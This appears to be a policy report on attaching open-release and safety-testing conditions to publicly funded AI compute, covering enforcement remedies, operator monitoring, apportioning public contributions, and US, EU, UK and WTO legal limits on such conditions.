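Suppose the legal-documents start-up accepts the offer and promises to publish its weights. It thinks it has a 30% chance of earning $10 million from a closed model and will otherwise earn nothing. Publishing a successful model would cost it $6 million, so before training it expects the promise to cost $1.8 million. If the model succeeds, the company faces the full $6 million loss, and the funder has nothing left to withhold because the company has already used all its computing hours. A company therefore has the strongest reason to break its promise when its model succeeds, and no reason to break it when the model has failed and there is nothing useful to share.

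**Releasing the hours by milestone** lets the funder keep some bargaining power for longer. The funder could release the 2 million hours in four parts, each worth $1 million, and require a report, a safety test or a dataset before releasing the next part. South Korea's reviews gave developers a similar reason to publish early. Milestones suit safety conditions well because a test costs much less than the hours that depend on it.

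But milestones can't guarantee that the funder gets the final model. If early results are excellent, the start-up can give up its last 500,000 hours, rent replacements for $1 million and avoid a $6 million loss. To prevent this, the funder would have to obtain the weights, or a firm right to them, before anyone knew whether the model was good.

**Depositing the weights with a third party** does this. Business customers have long made similar arrangements to get a program's source code if its supplier collapses. A public supercomputing centre could copy each checkpoint to a university or national library as training proceeds. The library would also need the right to publish the weights, so the start-up would sign an irrevocable licence at the outset, to take effect on a fixed date or after an independent panel approved release.

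The deposit also has to include the code needed to run the model, and someone has to test that the copy works. A start-up could still finish training a model on private chips, and the library would then receive a weaker version than customers did. Each deposit is another copy for thieves to target, so a dangerous model needs a library with much better security than most.

**A clawback** works best when the funder mainly wants its money back. The successful start-up would rather repay $4 million than lose $6 million by publishing, so the clawback lets it pay to avoid its duty to share. The Department of Energy offers its users much the same choice from the start. A funder that wants the model itself needs a deposit, or a repayment well above the value of the computing hours. Repayment of any size is a poor remedy for a safety breach, because it doesn't retrieve a dangerous model that someone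 has already copied.

Excluding a company from later calls for proposals is easy to enforce but usually a small loss to the company. The EU's competition chose four main winners from 94 proposals, so an average applicant had about a 4% chance of winning $4 million worth of computing. Missing one such competition would therefore cost an average applicant about $170,000. Exclusion matters much more to a university group that relies on the same supercomputer every year.

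A sale or bankruptcy affects each remedy differently:

| Remedy | If another company buys the start-up | If the start-up goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Hours by milestone | A rich buyer may not need the remaining hours | The funder gives the unused hours to someone else |
| Deposited weights | The library keeps its copy and its licence | The public can probably still get the model, though creditors may contest the licence |
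| Clawback | The debt stays with the start-up, which matters if the buyer takes only the model and staff | The funder joins the other creditors |
| Exclusion | The buyer may have no interest in public compute | Only the founders are affected, and only if the ban covers them personally |

Clawback is especially weak in a bankruptcy. If the start-up has $1 million left and owes $10 million, including the $4 million for its computing hours, dividing the money in proportion to each debt gives the funder $400,000. Lenders with a claim on specific assets would usually be paid first, leaving the funder even less.

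When a start-up is sold, the main danger is that the buyer takes the model and leaves the debt with an empty company. The contract can reduce this risk by requiring the funder's consent before the start-up transfers the weights, and by binding whoever receives them. An exclusion should cover successor companies and their directors, or the founders could reapply under a new name.

A funder also has to be willing to use these remedies. Officials who chose a company want to announce a success, and suing it would draw attention to their mistake. They may also fear bankrupting a start-up they were meant to help. Depositing the weights avoids most of this reluctance because they can be published automatically on the agreed date, without an official having to accuse anyone.

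### What the operator can see

The funder has to learn of the breach before it can apply a remedy. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with six compute providers and on public documents, found that providers already collect much of what they would need to monitor jobs. Billing records show which chips a customer used and for how long. Providers also measure electricity use and network traffic, and some record how hard each chip is working.

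From this, an operator can usually infer a job's type and how much compute it used. In a large training run, many chips stay steadily busy, exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the outside world. A service that answers users' questions has to communicate with those users, so its outside traffic looks different.

The operator can set a rough upper limit on how much compute a customer used by converting the customer's GPU-hours to FLOP, as a funder would when setting tiers. Counters inside the chips give a closer estimate because they record how many instructions the chips carried out.

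Researchers have trained software to recognise types of computing job. One group used records of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT supercomputer and distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to ordinary use, because researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and real users' software varies much more. Even at 95% accuracy, an operator that checked 2,000 jobs a month would misjudge about 100 of them, so it should ask the user about an unusual reading before imposing a penalty.

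A user could also try to hide what a job is by altering the program so that its activity looks different, which would probably slow it down, or by dividing a training run among several accounts and providers. Heim and colleagues compare the second method to splitting a bank transfer into small sums to avoid a report. They suggest that providers track how fast a customer uses compute as well as the running total, because each part of a divided run may stay below a limit on the total.

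Most safety and open-sharing conditions, however, concern things these measurements don't reveal. An operator can see that a job used 50,000 GPU-hours, but without access to the user's code and data, it can't tell which texts a model trained on or whether its developer ran a particular safety test, such as one for biological hazards.

Heim and colleagues think a technique called confidential computing may eventually help. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, contain a protected area where a program can run without the operator seeing its contents. The chip can then certify which test was run and what result it produced, so the user can prove the result without revealing anything else. In 2024, nobody had fully validated these methods under everyday conditions.

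Public funders may not need to wait for this. Heim and colleagues reject direct access to customers' code because commercial providers promise confidentiality and would lose business if they broke that promise. A government that gives away computing hours can require limited access in return. An evaluator could test the saved checkpoint on the supercomputer and examine the training data there without taking a copy. These terms would add to the burden of compliance in the acceptance calculation, and some companies would refuse to apply. If a cloud company supplies the hours, the government would have to write the same access into its contracts with both the provider and the user.

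### How much of a model did the public pay for?

Conditions are hardest to apply when a company uses public compute for only part of a model's development. Suppose a company spends 2 million GPU-hours of its own, worth $4 million, on training a 15-billion-parameter model like the university group's, which takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP. It then fine-tunes the model on 20 billion tokens of medical text, using a public machine. By the usual rule of thumb, the fine-tuning takes:

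6 × (15 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10⁹) = 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP

The public machine did 0.2% of the computing. On the same chips, that takes about 4,000 GPU-hours, worth $8,000.

Now suppose that the original model could have earned $1 million and the medical version earns $5 million. The amount the company owes for public help depends on how one counts it:

| Way of counting | Public contribution |
|---|---|
| Cost of renting the same hours | $8,000 |
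| Share of total compute, applied to income | $10,000 |
| Average of what fine-tuning adds with and without the original model | $2 million |
| Income that would disappear without the fine-tuning | $4 million |

The $4 million figure is a weaker claim for the public than it looks, because the same test can be applied to the private training. Without that training, the company would lose all $5 million, so the two contributions would add up to $9 million. The $2 million figure avoids this double counting by averaging what fine-tuning adds without an original model (nothing) and with one ($4 million). Economists call this kind of average a Shapley value, and it is a reasonable way to divide a gain between partners who need each other.

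But this company didn't need the public machine, because it could have rented the hours elsewhere for $8,000. It would not knowingly agree to owe $2 million, or to publish a model that cost it $4 million to train, in return for so little. The funder can therefore ask only for what a company would accept, whichever way of counting seems fairest. It could ask for more from a company that could not get the chips anywhere else.

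A company could also reverse the order, training its model on public machines, publishing it, and then fine-tuning it privately for customers. The public would have an open copy of the base model, which took 99.8% of the compute, but might find it hard to use without the fine-tuning that took the other 0.2%. This can still be a fair bargain if the funder understands that it is paying for a base model, not the finished product.

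Counting FLOP also misses indirect help. A company could run its failed experiments on the public machine and train the successful model on its own chips. Or it could use its public hours to produce synthetic training text for a private model. In both cases, no public compute would be used to train the final model, although the model might not exist without it.

A funder can avoid most of these calculations by requiring companies to share only specific files produced on its machine. For a model trained there from scratch, those files would include the weights. For experiments, they would be the code and results, and for synthetic text, the dataset. The medical company would have to share only its fine-tuning data and its changes to the weights, which it can often save as a small separate file called an adapter. An adapter is of little use without the original model, so if that model is closed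 and hospitals own the data, the funder should charge for the hours instead.

This works only if the company declares at the start which model it is bringing. Operators can partly check the declaration because they already meter the data customers move in and out. The company's model would arrive as a 30-gigabyte file, which would give operators a reason to question an application that promised training from scratch. But a large file could also be a dataset, so someone would have to open it to be sure.

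A safety condition shouldn't depend on how much of the computing the public paid for. A toxin-design model is equally dangerous whether the public paid for 0.2% of its training or all of it, so the company should have to test the finished model in full. The company may refuse to do that in return for $8,000 worth of computing, but then at least the public hasn't helped to build the model.

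## What may a US public body lawfully demand?

An American agency may lack the legal power to require a company to test its finished model in return for public compute, even if the company would agree to the test. The agency's power depends partly on the statute behind the programme, and the newest American programmes have little or no statutory basis.

### NAIRR and its donors

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research, launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot combined about $30 million of federal money with about $80 million in contributions from companies, and by September 2026 it had supported over 800 research projects, according to NSF. That month the agency set up an operations centre to turn the pilot into a lasting service. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer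 Center will receive $35 million over five years to run the centre. The award mainly covers coordination, a shared portal and user support, so NAIRR still depends on other providers for its machines.

NAIRR already has a mild open-sharing condition. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), a guide for applicants, explains that project results must be open and that teams must actively share them. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* adds that teams should make all project products public "to the extent possible". A trained model is presumably a product, but a team that wanted to keep the weights private could argue that releasing them was not possible.

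The pilot has no comparable safety condition. Reviewers consider whether a project fits NAIRR's focus areas, whether it is feasible and ready to start, whether the team is experienced, and how much computing it needs. None of the published criteria covers what other people might do with the finished model. Heim and Anderljung had wanted to close that gap with tiered access.

Companies supplied nearly three quarters of the pilot's value, and some chose who could use their gifts. NSF lists access to Anthropic's Claude for ten researchers working on climate change and up to $1 million in OpenAI credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts. Meta offered to support research on its Llama models, subject to their licences. A researcher who accepts such a gift must follow both NAIRR's rule on open results and the donor's terms. Someone who fine-tunes Llama, for example, cannot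 release the result on freer terms than Meta allows.

Donors also have some influence over how machines are allocated, because every provider has a representative on the committee that matches approved projects to machines. However, applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the companies. In its first call for proposals, the NAIRR Pilot told researchers who expected commercially valuable inventions to work directly with a provider that could accommodate them. By September 2025, Michael and Middelkoop listed the donated cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause".

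The US Constitution restrains governments, not private donors, so the legal limits on a condition depend on who imposes it. Anthropic may reserve its gift for climate researchers for any reason. But if NSF adopted a donor's condition as its own and enforced it, a court would probably treat it as a government condition.

### CalCompute and the Genesis Mission

California provided for CalCompute in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, but has not built it. The state plans a publicly owned cloud platform, inside the University of California if possible. According to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, CalCompute is meant to support AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" and to widen access to computing.

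A 14-member consortium is supposed to design CalCompute. The law, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, requires a report to the legislature by 1 January 2027 on costs, governance and the "parameters for use". Any conditions on users would first appear in those parameters. But the UC CalCompute Coalition reported that, as of May 2026, the legislature had not provided any money, and the consortium could not form until it did. There is no sign of the report, and unless a later budget provided the money, there is no consortium to write it.

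President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. It puts the Department of Energy in charge of combining federal supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one platform for research. The order directs the department to write standard agreements for outside partners, covering ownership, licensing, trade secrets, cybersecurity and the vetting of users. In December 2025 the department announced memoranda with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

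The published terms do not appear to require these partners to test their models for dangerous capabilities or release any weights. Many of the partners also supply technology to the government, so the department is in a weaker position to make demands than if it were giving them scarce computing.

### Does the agency have the power?

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, even when it hands out benefits. In 2017 the Justice Department told cities they would lose policing grants unless they helped with immigration enforcement. Several federal appeals courts held that Congress had not authorised the department to add those conditions, though the appeals court in New York disagreed.

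Congress has not passed a law establishing NAIRR. In 2020 it ordered only a task force to study the idea, so NSF runs the programme under its general power to support research. That power should cover terms about how recipients carry out a funded project, such as reports and ethics reviews. It is a much weaker basis for rules about the rest of a company's business.

A bill now in Congress would give safety conditions a firmer footing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), as its sponsors introduced it, would establish NAIRR in law and require its managers to:

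- set requirements on the privacy, ethics, safety, security and trustworthiness of AI systems that users develop with NAIRR's resources;
- review applications and audit research on the same matters;
- give a "significant percentage" of the computing to projects mainly about these topics, or others that show a project is in the public interest;
- create an open data commons where users can share data, code and models.

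The bill would also let NAIRR accept donations, but it does not settle whose terms prevail if a donor's conflict with the programme's. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) replaced the original text. The committee described the changes as conforming and technical, so the safety requirements may well have survived. It sent the bill to the full House by 29 votes to 0. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

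Agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they adopt it, but the Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules about grants, benefits, contracts and public property. NSF could therefore probably add a testing clause to its next call without a formal consultation. Some agencies have given up this exemption or are subject to stricter statutes of their own. The Paperwork Reduction Act can also apply to a safety condition. An agency that puts the same questions to ten or more people, for example in a standard risk-assessment form, generally needs approval from the White House budget office after a period for public comment. Even when an agency need not consult the public, a court can strike down a condition that the agency has not reasonably explained.

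### Speech inside and outside the project

Under the unconstitutional-conditions doctrine, the government may not use a benefit to make someone give up a constitutional right, even if it had no duty to offer the benefit. The right most likely to matter for AI developers is freedom of speech, which includes the freedom not to express the government's views.

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), grant recipients and doctors challenged the rules for federal family-planning grants. A funded project could not counsel patients about abortion or refer them for one, and a clinic that did so with other money had to keep that work physically and financially separate. The Supreme Court upheld the rules 5–4, reasoning that the government may pay for one activity without paying for another, and that clinics remained free to discuss abortion outside the funded project.

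In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to two, Congress's requirement that organisations receiving federal money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad have a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups had objected that they would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help and have to censor their privately funded discussions. The Court accepted that Congress could bar recipients from using federal money to promote prostitution. But it reasoned that an organisation cannot hold a belief only while it is spending federal money, so the requirement also controlled what recipients could say outside the federal programme.

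Suppose a start-up trains a medical model on a NAIRR machine and two other models on its own chips. Under *Rust*, the government has broad freedom to decide what the medical project should produce, but the 2013 case bars it from using that project to make the start-up profess the government's view about all three models.

The boundary is less clear than this example suggests. The Court recognised in 2013 that the government could always define a programme broadly enough to include any condition it wanted. NSF could, for instance, announce that it was funding "companies committed to safe AI" and then present any pledge as part of the programme. A court would probably treat that definition as a pretext, but rulings in less obvious cases will be hard to predict.

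It also matters whether a condition governs speech. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court upheld a law that withheld federal money from universities if their law schools kept out military recruiters. The Court reasoned that the law governed what the schools did and left them free to criticise the military. Running a safety test similarly looks more like conduct than speech. Publishing model weights is harder to classify. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but weights are a list of several billion numbers in which nobody can read ideas. No court appears to have decided whether weights are speech.

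### Who owns the results?

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, nonprofits and small companies keep ownership of inventions they make with federal research money. A later presidential policy extended similar treatment to large companies. In return, the recipient must report each invention, and the government gets a free licence to use it. The agency can also "march in" and require the owner to license the invention to others, for example if the owner is not bringing it to practical use, though no agency has ever done so.

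The act covers only inventions that may be patentable. A new training method could qualify, but a particular set of weights probably could not. The act therefore gives agencies no general right to demand the weights, but it does not forbid them from asking for them.

Federal data rights may be more useful. Under the standard rules for grants, recipients can keep the copyright in their work, but the government may obtain the data they produce, publish it, and let others use it for federal purposes. Many research contracts go further and give the government unlimited rights in data that the contractor first produces under the contract. Those contracts usually define data as recorded information in any form, including software, which is probably broad enough to cover model weights, though no court appears to have ruled on this either. Even if weights count as data, the government's right to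 obtain them does not require the developer to publish them, document them or help anyone run them.

These rules may not apply if the recipient gets only machine time. Bayh-Dole applies to a "funding agreement", which it defines as a contract, grant or cooperative agreement for research that the federal government funds at least in part. The government could argue that free computing is funding in kind, since taxpayers pay for the chips and electricity. The recipient could reply that it receives no money and is doing its own research, not carrying out a project for the agency.

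The regulations under the act offer some support for the start-up. In their example, a project buys an instrument with federal money, and someone later uses it to make an invention. The act does not cover the invention if the later work uses only private funds and costs the federal project nothing. Free supercomputer time does cost the government something, so the example does not settle the matter, and no court appears to have decided it.

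For most university projects, the answer makes little difference, because the team also has a federal grant that carries the usual rules. It matters most for a start-up whose only public support is computing. The Department of Energy avoids much of the uncertainty by settling ownership in its user agreements, and other agencies would be wise to do the same.

### Three clauses

An agency that wanted the start-up to behave responsibly and share its work might propose any of these clauses:

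| | "Test the funded model for dangerous capabilities" | "Release the funded model's weights" | "Adopt a safety policy for all your models" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agency's power** | Probably within a general power to support research | Probably the same, if the call announces it | Doubtful without a specific statute |
| **Free speech** | Mainly conduct, inside the project | Perhaps speech, but inside the project | May impose official views outside the project |
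| **Ownership** | Few problems | Possible conflicts with patents, data owners and existing licences | Few problems |
| **Legal risk** | Low | Moderate | High |

The testing clause is the legally safest. It concerns only the model that the public helped to build, and research funders have long required safeguards for experiments on people and work with dangerous organisms. The start-up may have to report its results to the agency, but reporting on funded work is a normal term of a grant. Requiring the start-up to publish the results would be riskier, and requiring it to endorse the agency's opinion of them would be riskier still. The agency should name the tests it requires or the abilities it is worried about, because "dangerous" alone would not tell the start-up what to test for and would give officials too much room to treat applicants differently.

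The testing clause is less legally secure if the start-up uses the public machine only to fine-tune its medical model, because testing the finished model would also examine abilities that came from private training. The clause is probably still lawful because it concerns the project's output, but the agency should announce it before the start-up accepts the computing time.

The release clause fits *Rust* fairly well, because the government can choose to pay for public models and not private ones. NSF already does something similar with ACCESS, its scheme for sharing research computers, which requires companies to be prepared to publish their work and does not support proprietary projects. The Department of Energy likewise charges users who want to keep their results private. NSF is more generous with some of its cash grants. Its small-business programme takes no equity and lets companies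 keep full ownership of their intellectual property.

Ownership is the main legal difficulty with releasing weights. If the start-up's model contains someone else's weights, the start-up may have no right to publish them. Requiring the Apache 2.0 licence could also affect patents, because the licence lets every user practise the contributor's patents that the released work necessarily uses. If the Bayh-Dole Act applies, the start-up could argue that the agency was taking away much of what the act lets the start-up keep. An agency can depart from the act's normal terms in exceptional circumstances, but must justify doing so. The agency could reduce the conflict by requiring only a licence to the weights and giving the start-up time to file for patents before release.

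A safety policy for all of the start-up's models is the riskiest demand. It would cover two models that the public did not pay for, and might require the company to endorse an official position on how dangerous AI is. Such a requirement would closely resemble the one on prostitution that the Supreme Court struck down. If the company also had to publish the policy, it could cite a 2024 ruling by a federal appeals court in California. The court held that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

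The government could reasonably argue that many federal conditions apply to a whole organisation. A university that accepts federal money may not discriminate in its other programmes, grant recipients must maintain a drug-free workplace policy, and the NIH guidelines on engineered DNA also cover privately funded work. A clause that required specific tests on every model, but no statement of belief, would be more like these rules and might survive a free-speech challenge. But Congress wrote the discrimination and drug-free workplace rules into statutes, and NSF has no comparable statute for AI safety.

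No court appears to have ruled on any of the three clauses. An agency that wanted a safety policy could limit its legal risk by asking for a written procedure that covered only models trained with its computing.

### When the government changes its mind

NAIRR's priorities changed after the 2024 election. Its first call emphasised projects on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", including research on making models meet safety guarantees. President Biden had used almost the same phrase in the 2023 executive order that directed NSF to launch the pilot. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. By September 2025, none of NAIRR's focus areas mentioned safety by name, and the first on the list was AI methods for scientific discovery and for improving "interpretability, security and trust".

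NSF could make this change without a new law because the list only affected which projects it preferred. Duties in a signed agreement are harder to change, but agencies often reserve the right to end the agreement. In August 2025, Trump ordered agencies to add terms to their discretionary grants that let them cancel awards that no longer serve agency priorities. The same month, in a dispute over health research, the Supreme Court indicated that researchers challenging cancelled grants would generally have to go to the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money. If that court treated computing agreements the same way, a team that lost its allocation halfway through training might win damages years later but would be unlikely to regain access to the machine.

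A statute such as the CREATE AI Act would be harder to reverse, since a new president could not repeal it alone. But the program's managers would still set the safety requirements and decide how strictly to audit them, so an unsympathetic administration could require very little without changing the law. It could also write new conditions with different aims, though the 2013 ruling would prevent it from demanding a pledge of political loyalty covering all of a company's models, just as it prevents a safety pledge that broad.

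## What limits do European, British and trade law set?

An American agency has to show that it may impose a condition, but a European or British one first has to show that it may give a company free computing at all. Subsidy law covers free computing as well as cash, because a million GPU-hours can help a company as much as a €2 million grant. Some conditions make an award easier to defend under that law.

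### When free computing is state aid

EU law prohibits state aid unless an exemption applies or the European Commission approves it. Under Article 107(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, help counts as state aid if it meets all of these tests:

- The recipient is an "undertaking", meaning that it offers goods or services on a market.
- The help comes from state resources, and the state is responsible for the decision to give it.
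- The recipient gets something it could not have got on normal market terms.
- Only certain companies or sectors benefit.
- The help could distort competition and affect trade between member states.

Suppose a national supercomputing centre gives the legal-documents start-up 200,000 free GPU-hours. At €2 an hour, the company saves €400,000 in rent, and the award very probably meets all five tests.

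A university doing independent research usually fails the first test, so its free computing hours are not aid. ufsn.dk's *State Aid Rules*, a Danish government page, warns that funding for research organisations can still be aid, for example when they sell services. The Commission also treats sharing results widely, on equal terms for everyone, as a non-economic activity. A commons condition can therefore help keep a university project outside the state aid rules, but not the project of a company that plans to sell a product.

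If a member state gives aid without the necessary approval, the Commission can order it to recover the money with interest up to ten years later. A start-up would then have to pay for computing hours it had used long ago, even if it had complied fully with its contract.

### The small-aid ceiling and the research exemption

Small awards are exempt from these rules. Since January 2024 a member state has been able to give a company up to €300,000 of "de minimis" aid over any three years without notifying the Commission. That covers 150,000 GPU-hours at €2 an hour, or 75,000 at €4. The ceiling applies to all the de minimis aid that a company and its linked firms receive from that country, so a start-up that had already received €100,000 of it could take only 100,000 hours at €2 an hour.

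Larger awards can use the General Block Exemption Regulation, which lets governments support research without prior approval if they pay no more than a set share of the project's costs. The share depends on the company's size and the type of work, such as industrial research (seeking new knowledge that could lead to a product) or experimental development (using existing knowledge to build one). A company can get up to 15 percentage points more if it shares its results widely, with a maximum share of 80%.

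| Type of work | Small company | Medium-sized company | Large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial research | 70%, or 80% with sharing | 60%, or 75% | 50%, or 65% |
| Experimental development | 45%, or 60% with sharing | 35%, or 50% | 25%, or 40% |

A duty to share can therefore greatly increase the amount of computing a company may receive. Suppose a small company spends €600,000 of its own money on staff and other costs to develop a model. If it keeps the results private, free computing can make up to 45% of the total cost, or about €490,000 (245,000 GPU-hours). If it shares them, the limit rises to 60%, or €900,000 (450,000 GPU-hours).

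However, the regulation sets a low standard for sharing. Conference papers, open-access publications or open-source software can qualify, so a company might earn the bonus without releasing its weights. It can also earn the bonus by offering licences to its protected results at a market price, provided it treats all interested parties in the European Economic Area equally. A funder that wants open weights must therefore require them in its own terms.

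Safety tests earn no bonus, although their cost can probably count towards the project's total. If an award is too large for the exemption, the Commission weighs its benefits against the harm to competition, and a safety condition might then count in the award's favour. A condition that only restates the AI Act would help much less. The rules on energy-efficiency aid (EUR-Lex, 2023) bar governments from paying companies to meet EU standards already in force. The research rules have no identical ban, but by the same reasoning it would be hard to present legal compliance as a benefit of the subsidy.

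A separate exemption covers building or upgrading the supercomputer itself. *Investment aid for research infrastructures* (2014) requires the operator to charge a market price and open the facility to several users on transparent, non-discriminatory terms. Companies that financed at least 10% of the investment can get preferential access. Free hours for a start-up therefore need a different legal basis.

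The current block exemption regulation expires at the end of 2026, after which existing schemes have a six-month adjustment period. From February to April, the European Commission's *Public consultation on the draft for a new General Block Exemption Regulation* (2026) sought comments on a replacement. In late October, the university network The Guild's *Universities call for smarter State aid rules to strengthen Europe’s innovation capacity* (2026) still described the replacement as a draft.

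According to Lexxion's *The Draft New GBER*, the draft would allow higher rates for small amounts of research aid and let governments combine industrial research and experimental development in one "applied research" category. It would also help some start-ups that EU law classes as companies in difficulty because they have used up so much of their capital. The current regulation excludes such companies from most aid.

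### Whose hours are they?

The EU's own computing time is not state aid if an EU body controls it and no member state decides who gets it. The EU and the participating countries each control a share of the time on EuroHPC's AI supercomputers, and only the countries' share counts as state resources.

Suppose the start-up gets 200,000 hours from the EU's share of a machine and another 200,000 from the national share. The computing is worth €800,000 in total, but only the €400,000 from the national share is state aid. Lexxion notes that governments can generally ignore direct EU funding when they check the limits on their own aid. The current rules still cap total public funding for the same costs at the most generous applicable EU rate.

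The 2 million computing hours that each winner of the EU's 2024 competition received probably fell outside state aid law because they came through EuroHPC. If a national government had given a company the same hours, the aid would have been worth about €4 million, more than 13 times the small-aid ceiling. Who controls the money matters more than where it comes from. If the EU pays a national ministry and the ministry chooses the companies, the hours become state resources.

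### Access to the AI Research Resource

Britain left the EU state aid system and now has its own rules. Under these, when a company uses the AI Research Resource, UKRI already limits the share of the project's eligible costs that free computing can cover, and the company has to fund the rest. Academic organisations are exempt from this requirement.

UKRI's published limits for companies match the EU's basic rates but include no bonus for sharing results. A small company doing experimental development can receive computing worth at most 45% of a project's total cost. If it wanted 1 million GPU-hours, worth £2 million at £2 an hour, the project would have to cost at least £4.4 million, with the company covering the other £2.4 million itself. Even the 10,000 hours for first-time users would require about £24,000 of other spending.

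The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* also requires every project to take place in Britain and aim to bring benefits there. The routes differ mainly in size and eligibility:

| Route | Who can apply | Maximum award | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers from universities, companies and other organisations | 10,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | Open |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies developing AI products | 20,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | Open when the government updated its guidance in June 2026 |
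| AI open access call | Universities, companies and public bodies | 1.4 million GPU-hours over 6 or 12 months | Closed in July 2026 |
| Sovereign AI | Start-ups with substantial AI research in Britain | 1 million GPU-hours | Latest round closed |
| Cloud access call | Small and medium-sized companies | £400,000 of cloud credits | Closed in July 2026 |

Gateway users who have used over 90% of their hours can ask once for another 50%, but UKRI must reassess the subsidy first. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* adds due diligence for start-ups and selects them partly for their strategic relevance to Britain. None of these routes requires every recipient to release model weights openly or test for dangerous capabilities.

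The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published by DSIT, then the science ministry, lists "Inclusivity, but not equality" among its allocation principles. Anyone may apply, but projects with credible plans and clear outcomes get priority. This preference is compatible with equal treatment if officials apply the same criteria to every applicant.

### The Subsidy Control Act

Under the Subsidy Control Act 2022, a public body gives a subsidy if it uses public resources to confer an economic advantage on particular enterprises, and this could affect competition or investment within Britain or trade or investment with other countries. Free hours for the legal-documents start-up would normally qualify. Before giving a subsidy, a public body must usually check it against seven principles:

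1. It pursues a specific aim that remedies a market failure or addresses a social inequality.
2. It is proportionate and no larger than necessary.
3. It changes what the recipient does.
4. It does not normally pay for things the recipient would have funded anyway.
5. A less distorting policy could not achieve the same aim.
6. Its design limits harm to competition and investment.
7. Its benefits outweigh its harms.

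A commons condition could help with several of these. Competitors can also use open weights, which limits the harm to competition, and the duty to publish changes the developer's behaviour. A safety condition can address a market failure, because a developer doesn't bear all the harm a dangerous model causes. But neither condition would justify giving computing hours to a rich company that would have trained the same model without them.

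Officials can often skip this assessment because the Act allows up to £315,000 of "minimal financial assistance" to an enterprise over the current financial year and the previous two. This covers about 157,000 GPU-hours at £2 an hour. The credits in the *Cloud access call* could exceed the limit, which may be one reason the department planned to use a different exemption, the research, development and innovation streamlined route.

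The UK government's *Research, Development and Innovation Streamlined Route* (2023) lets any British public body give certain research subsidies until 4 January 2029 without checking each one against the seven principles. The body must still follow the route's limits and publish objective selection criteria in advance. The arguments about openness and safety therefore matter most for awards that are too large or unusual for the route. The government's *Research, Development and Innovation Streamlined Route Guidance* advises officials to make the assessment of these awards proportionate to the risk of distortion.

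A university's position can also change during a project. For another programme, UKRI (2026) requires recipients that have declared their award subsidy-free to report immediately any change that might make the declaration untrue. A similar clause would require a group that began with open research and then decided to sell its model to report that change.

EU state aid law still applies to some British awards through the Windsor Framework, the agreement on Northern Ireland's trade. The main risk comes from subsidies that affect trade in goods between Northern Ireland and the EU, such as free computing for a Belfast manufacturer that uses AI to design its products.

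### World trade rules

The World Trade Organization's subsidies agreement prohibits subsidies that depend on exports or on using domestic goods over imported ones. A member can challenge other subsidies if they favour particular companies or industries and harm its interests, for example by injuring its producers. Free computing can count as a subsidy, because the agreement covers services that a government provides. The agreement excludes general infrastructure, but a supercomputer that officials reserve for chosen projects may not fit that exception.

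The agreement once gave research subsidies special protection, provided the government's share of the costs stayed within set limits. This protection lapsed at the end of 1999, and WTO members did not renew it. A scientific purpose or a duty to publish therefore gives a subsidy no automatic defence today.

The agreement applies only to trade in goods, so it probably does not cover a company that offers its language model as an online service. The WTO's services agreement has no comparable subsidy rules, but a country that has promised equal treatment to foreign firms in a service sector may still break that promise by subsidising only its own firms.

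Trade in goods becomes relevant when a manufacturer uses the computing. Suppose a carmaker receives 1 million GPU-hours, worth €2 million, and uses them to design a battery for cars that earn €500 million in export sales. An importing country could investigate and try to impose a duty to offset the subsidy. But the agreement requires countries to end such an investigation if the subsidy is below 1% of the goods' value, and here it is 0.4%.

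Conditions that favour domestic firms are usually safer than conditions that favour domestic equipment. World trade rules generally allow a government to limit subsidies to its own producers of goods. But requiring those producers to use domestically made chips would come close to breaching the outright ban on subsidies that depend on using domestic goods. Britain's Subsidy Control Act extends this ban to services, so a voucher that companies could spend only with British cloud providers would also be risky.

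Governments cannot use the EU block exemption for aid that requires a company to have its headquarters in their country or use national products or services, or that bars it from exploiting its research results in other member states. A French commons condition that let only French companies use a model would therefore be much harder to defend than one that required release to everyone.

A government has more freedom when it chooses equipment for its own machine, because procurement law then applies, and it has exceptions for security. The Council of the European Union allows EuroHPC to act as the first user of AI supercomputers built mainly with European technology, and to restrict suppliers for security reasons. Start-ups given time on these machines have not had to buy European chips.

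Naver Cloud lost its place under South Korea's originality rule for using ready-made Chinese weights, which resembles a penalty for using a foreign component. If weights were goods, another government could argue that the rule favoured domestic products. But WTO members have never settled whether files sent over the internet are goods, so a complaint would be difficult.

Companies can't bring WTO cases. A government that loses one can stall the dispute by appealing, because the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019. A modest computing programme is unlikely to provoke a case, but domestic-content terms would still be unwise because they give trading partners an easy reason to retaliate.

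### When the recipient cannot lawfully share

A recipient can promise to publish a model or dataset and then discover that someone else owns part of it. The obstacle to publishing depends on what went into the model.

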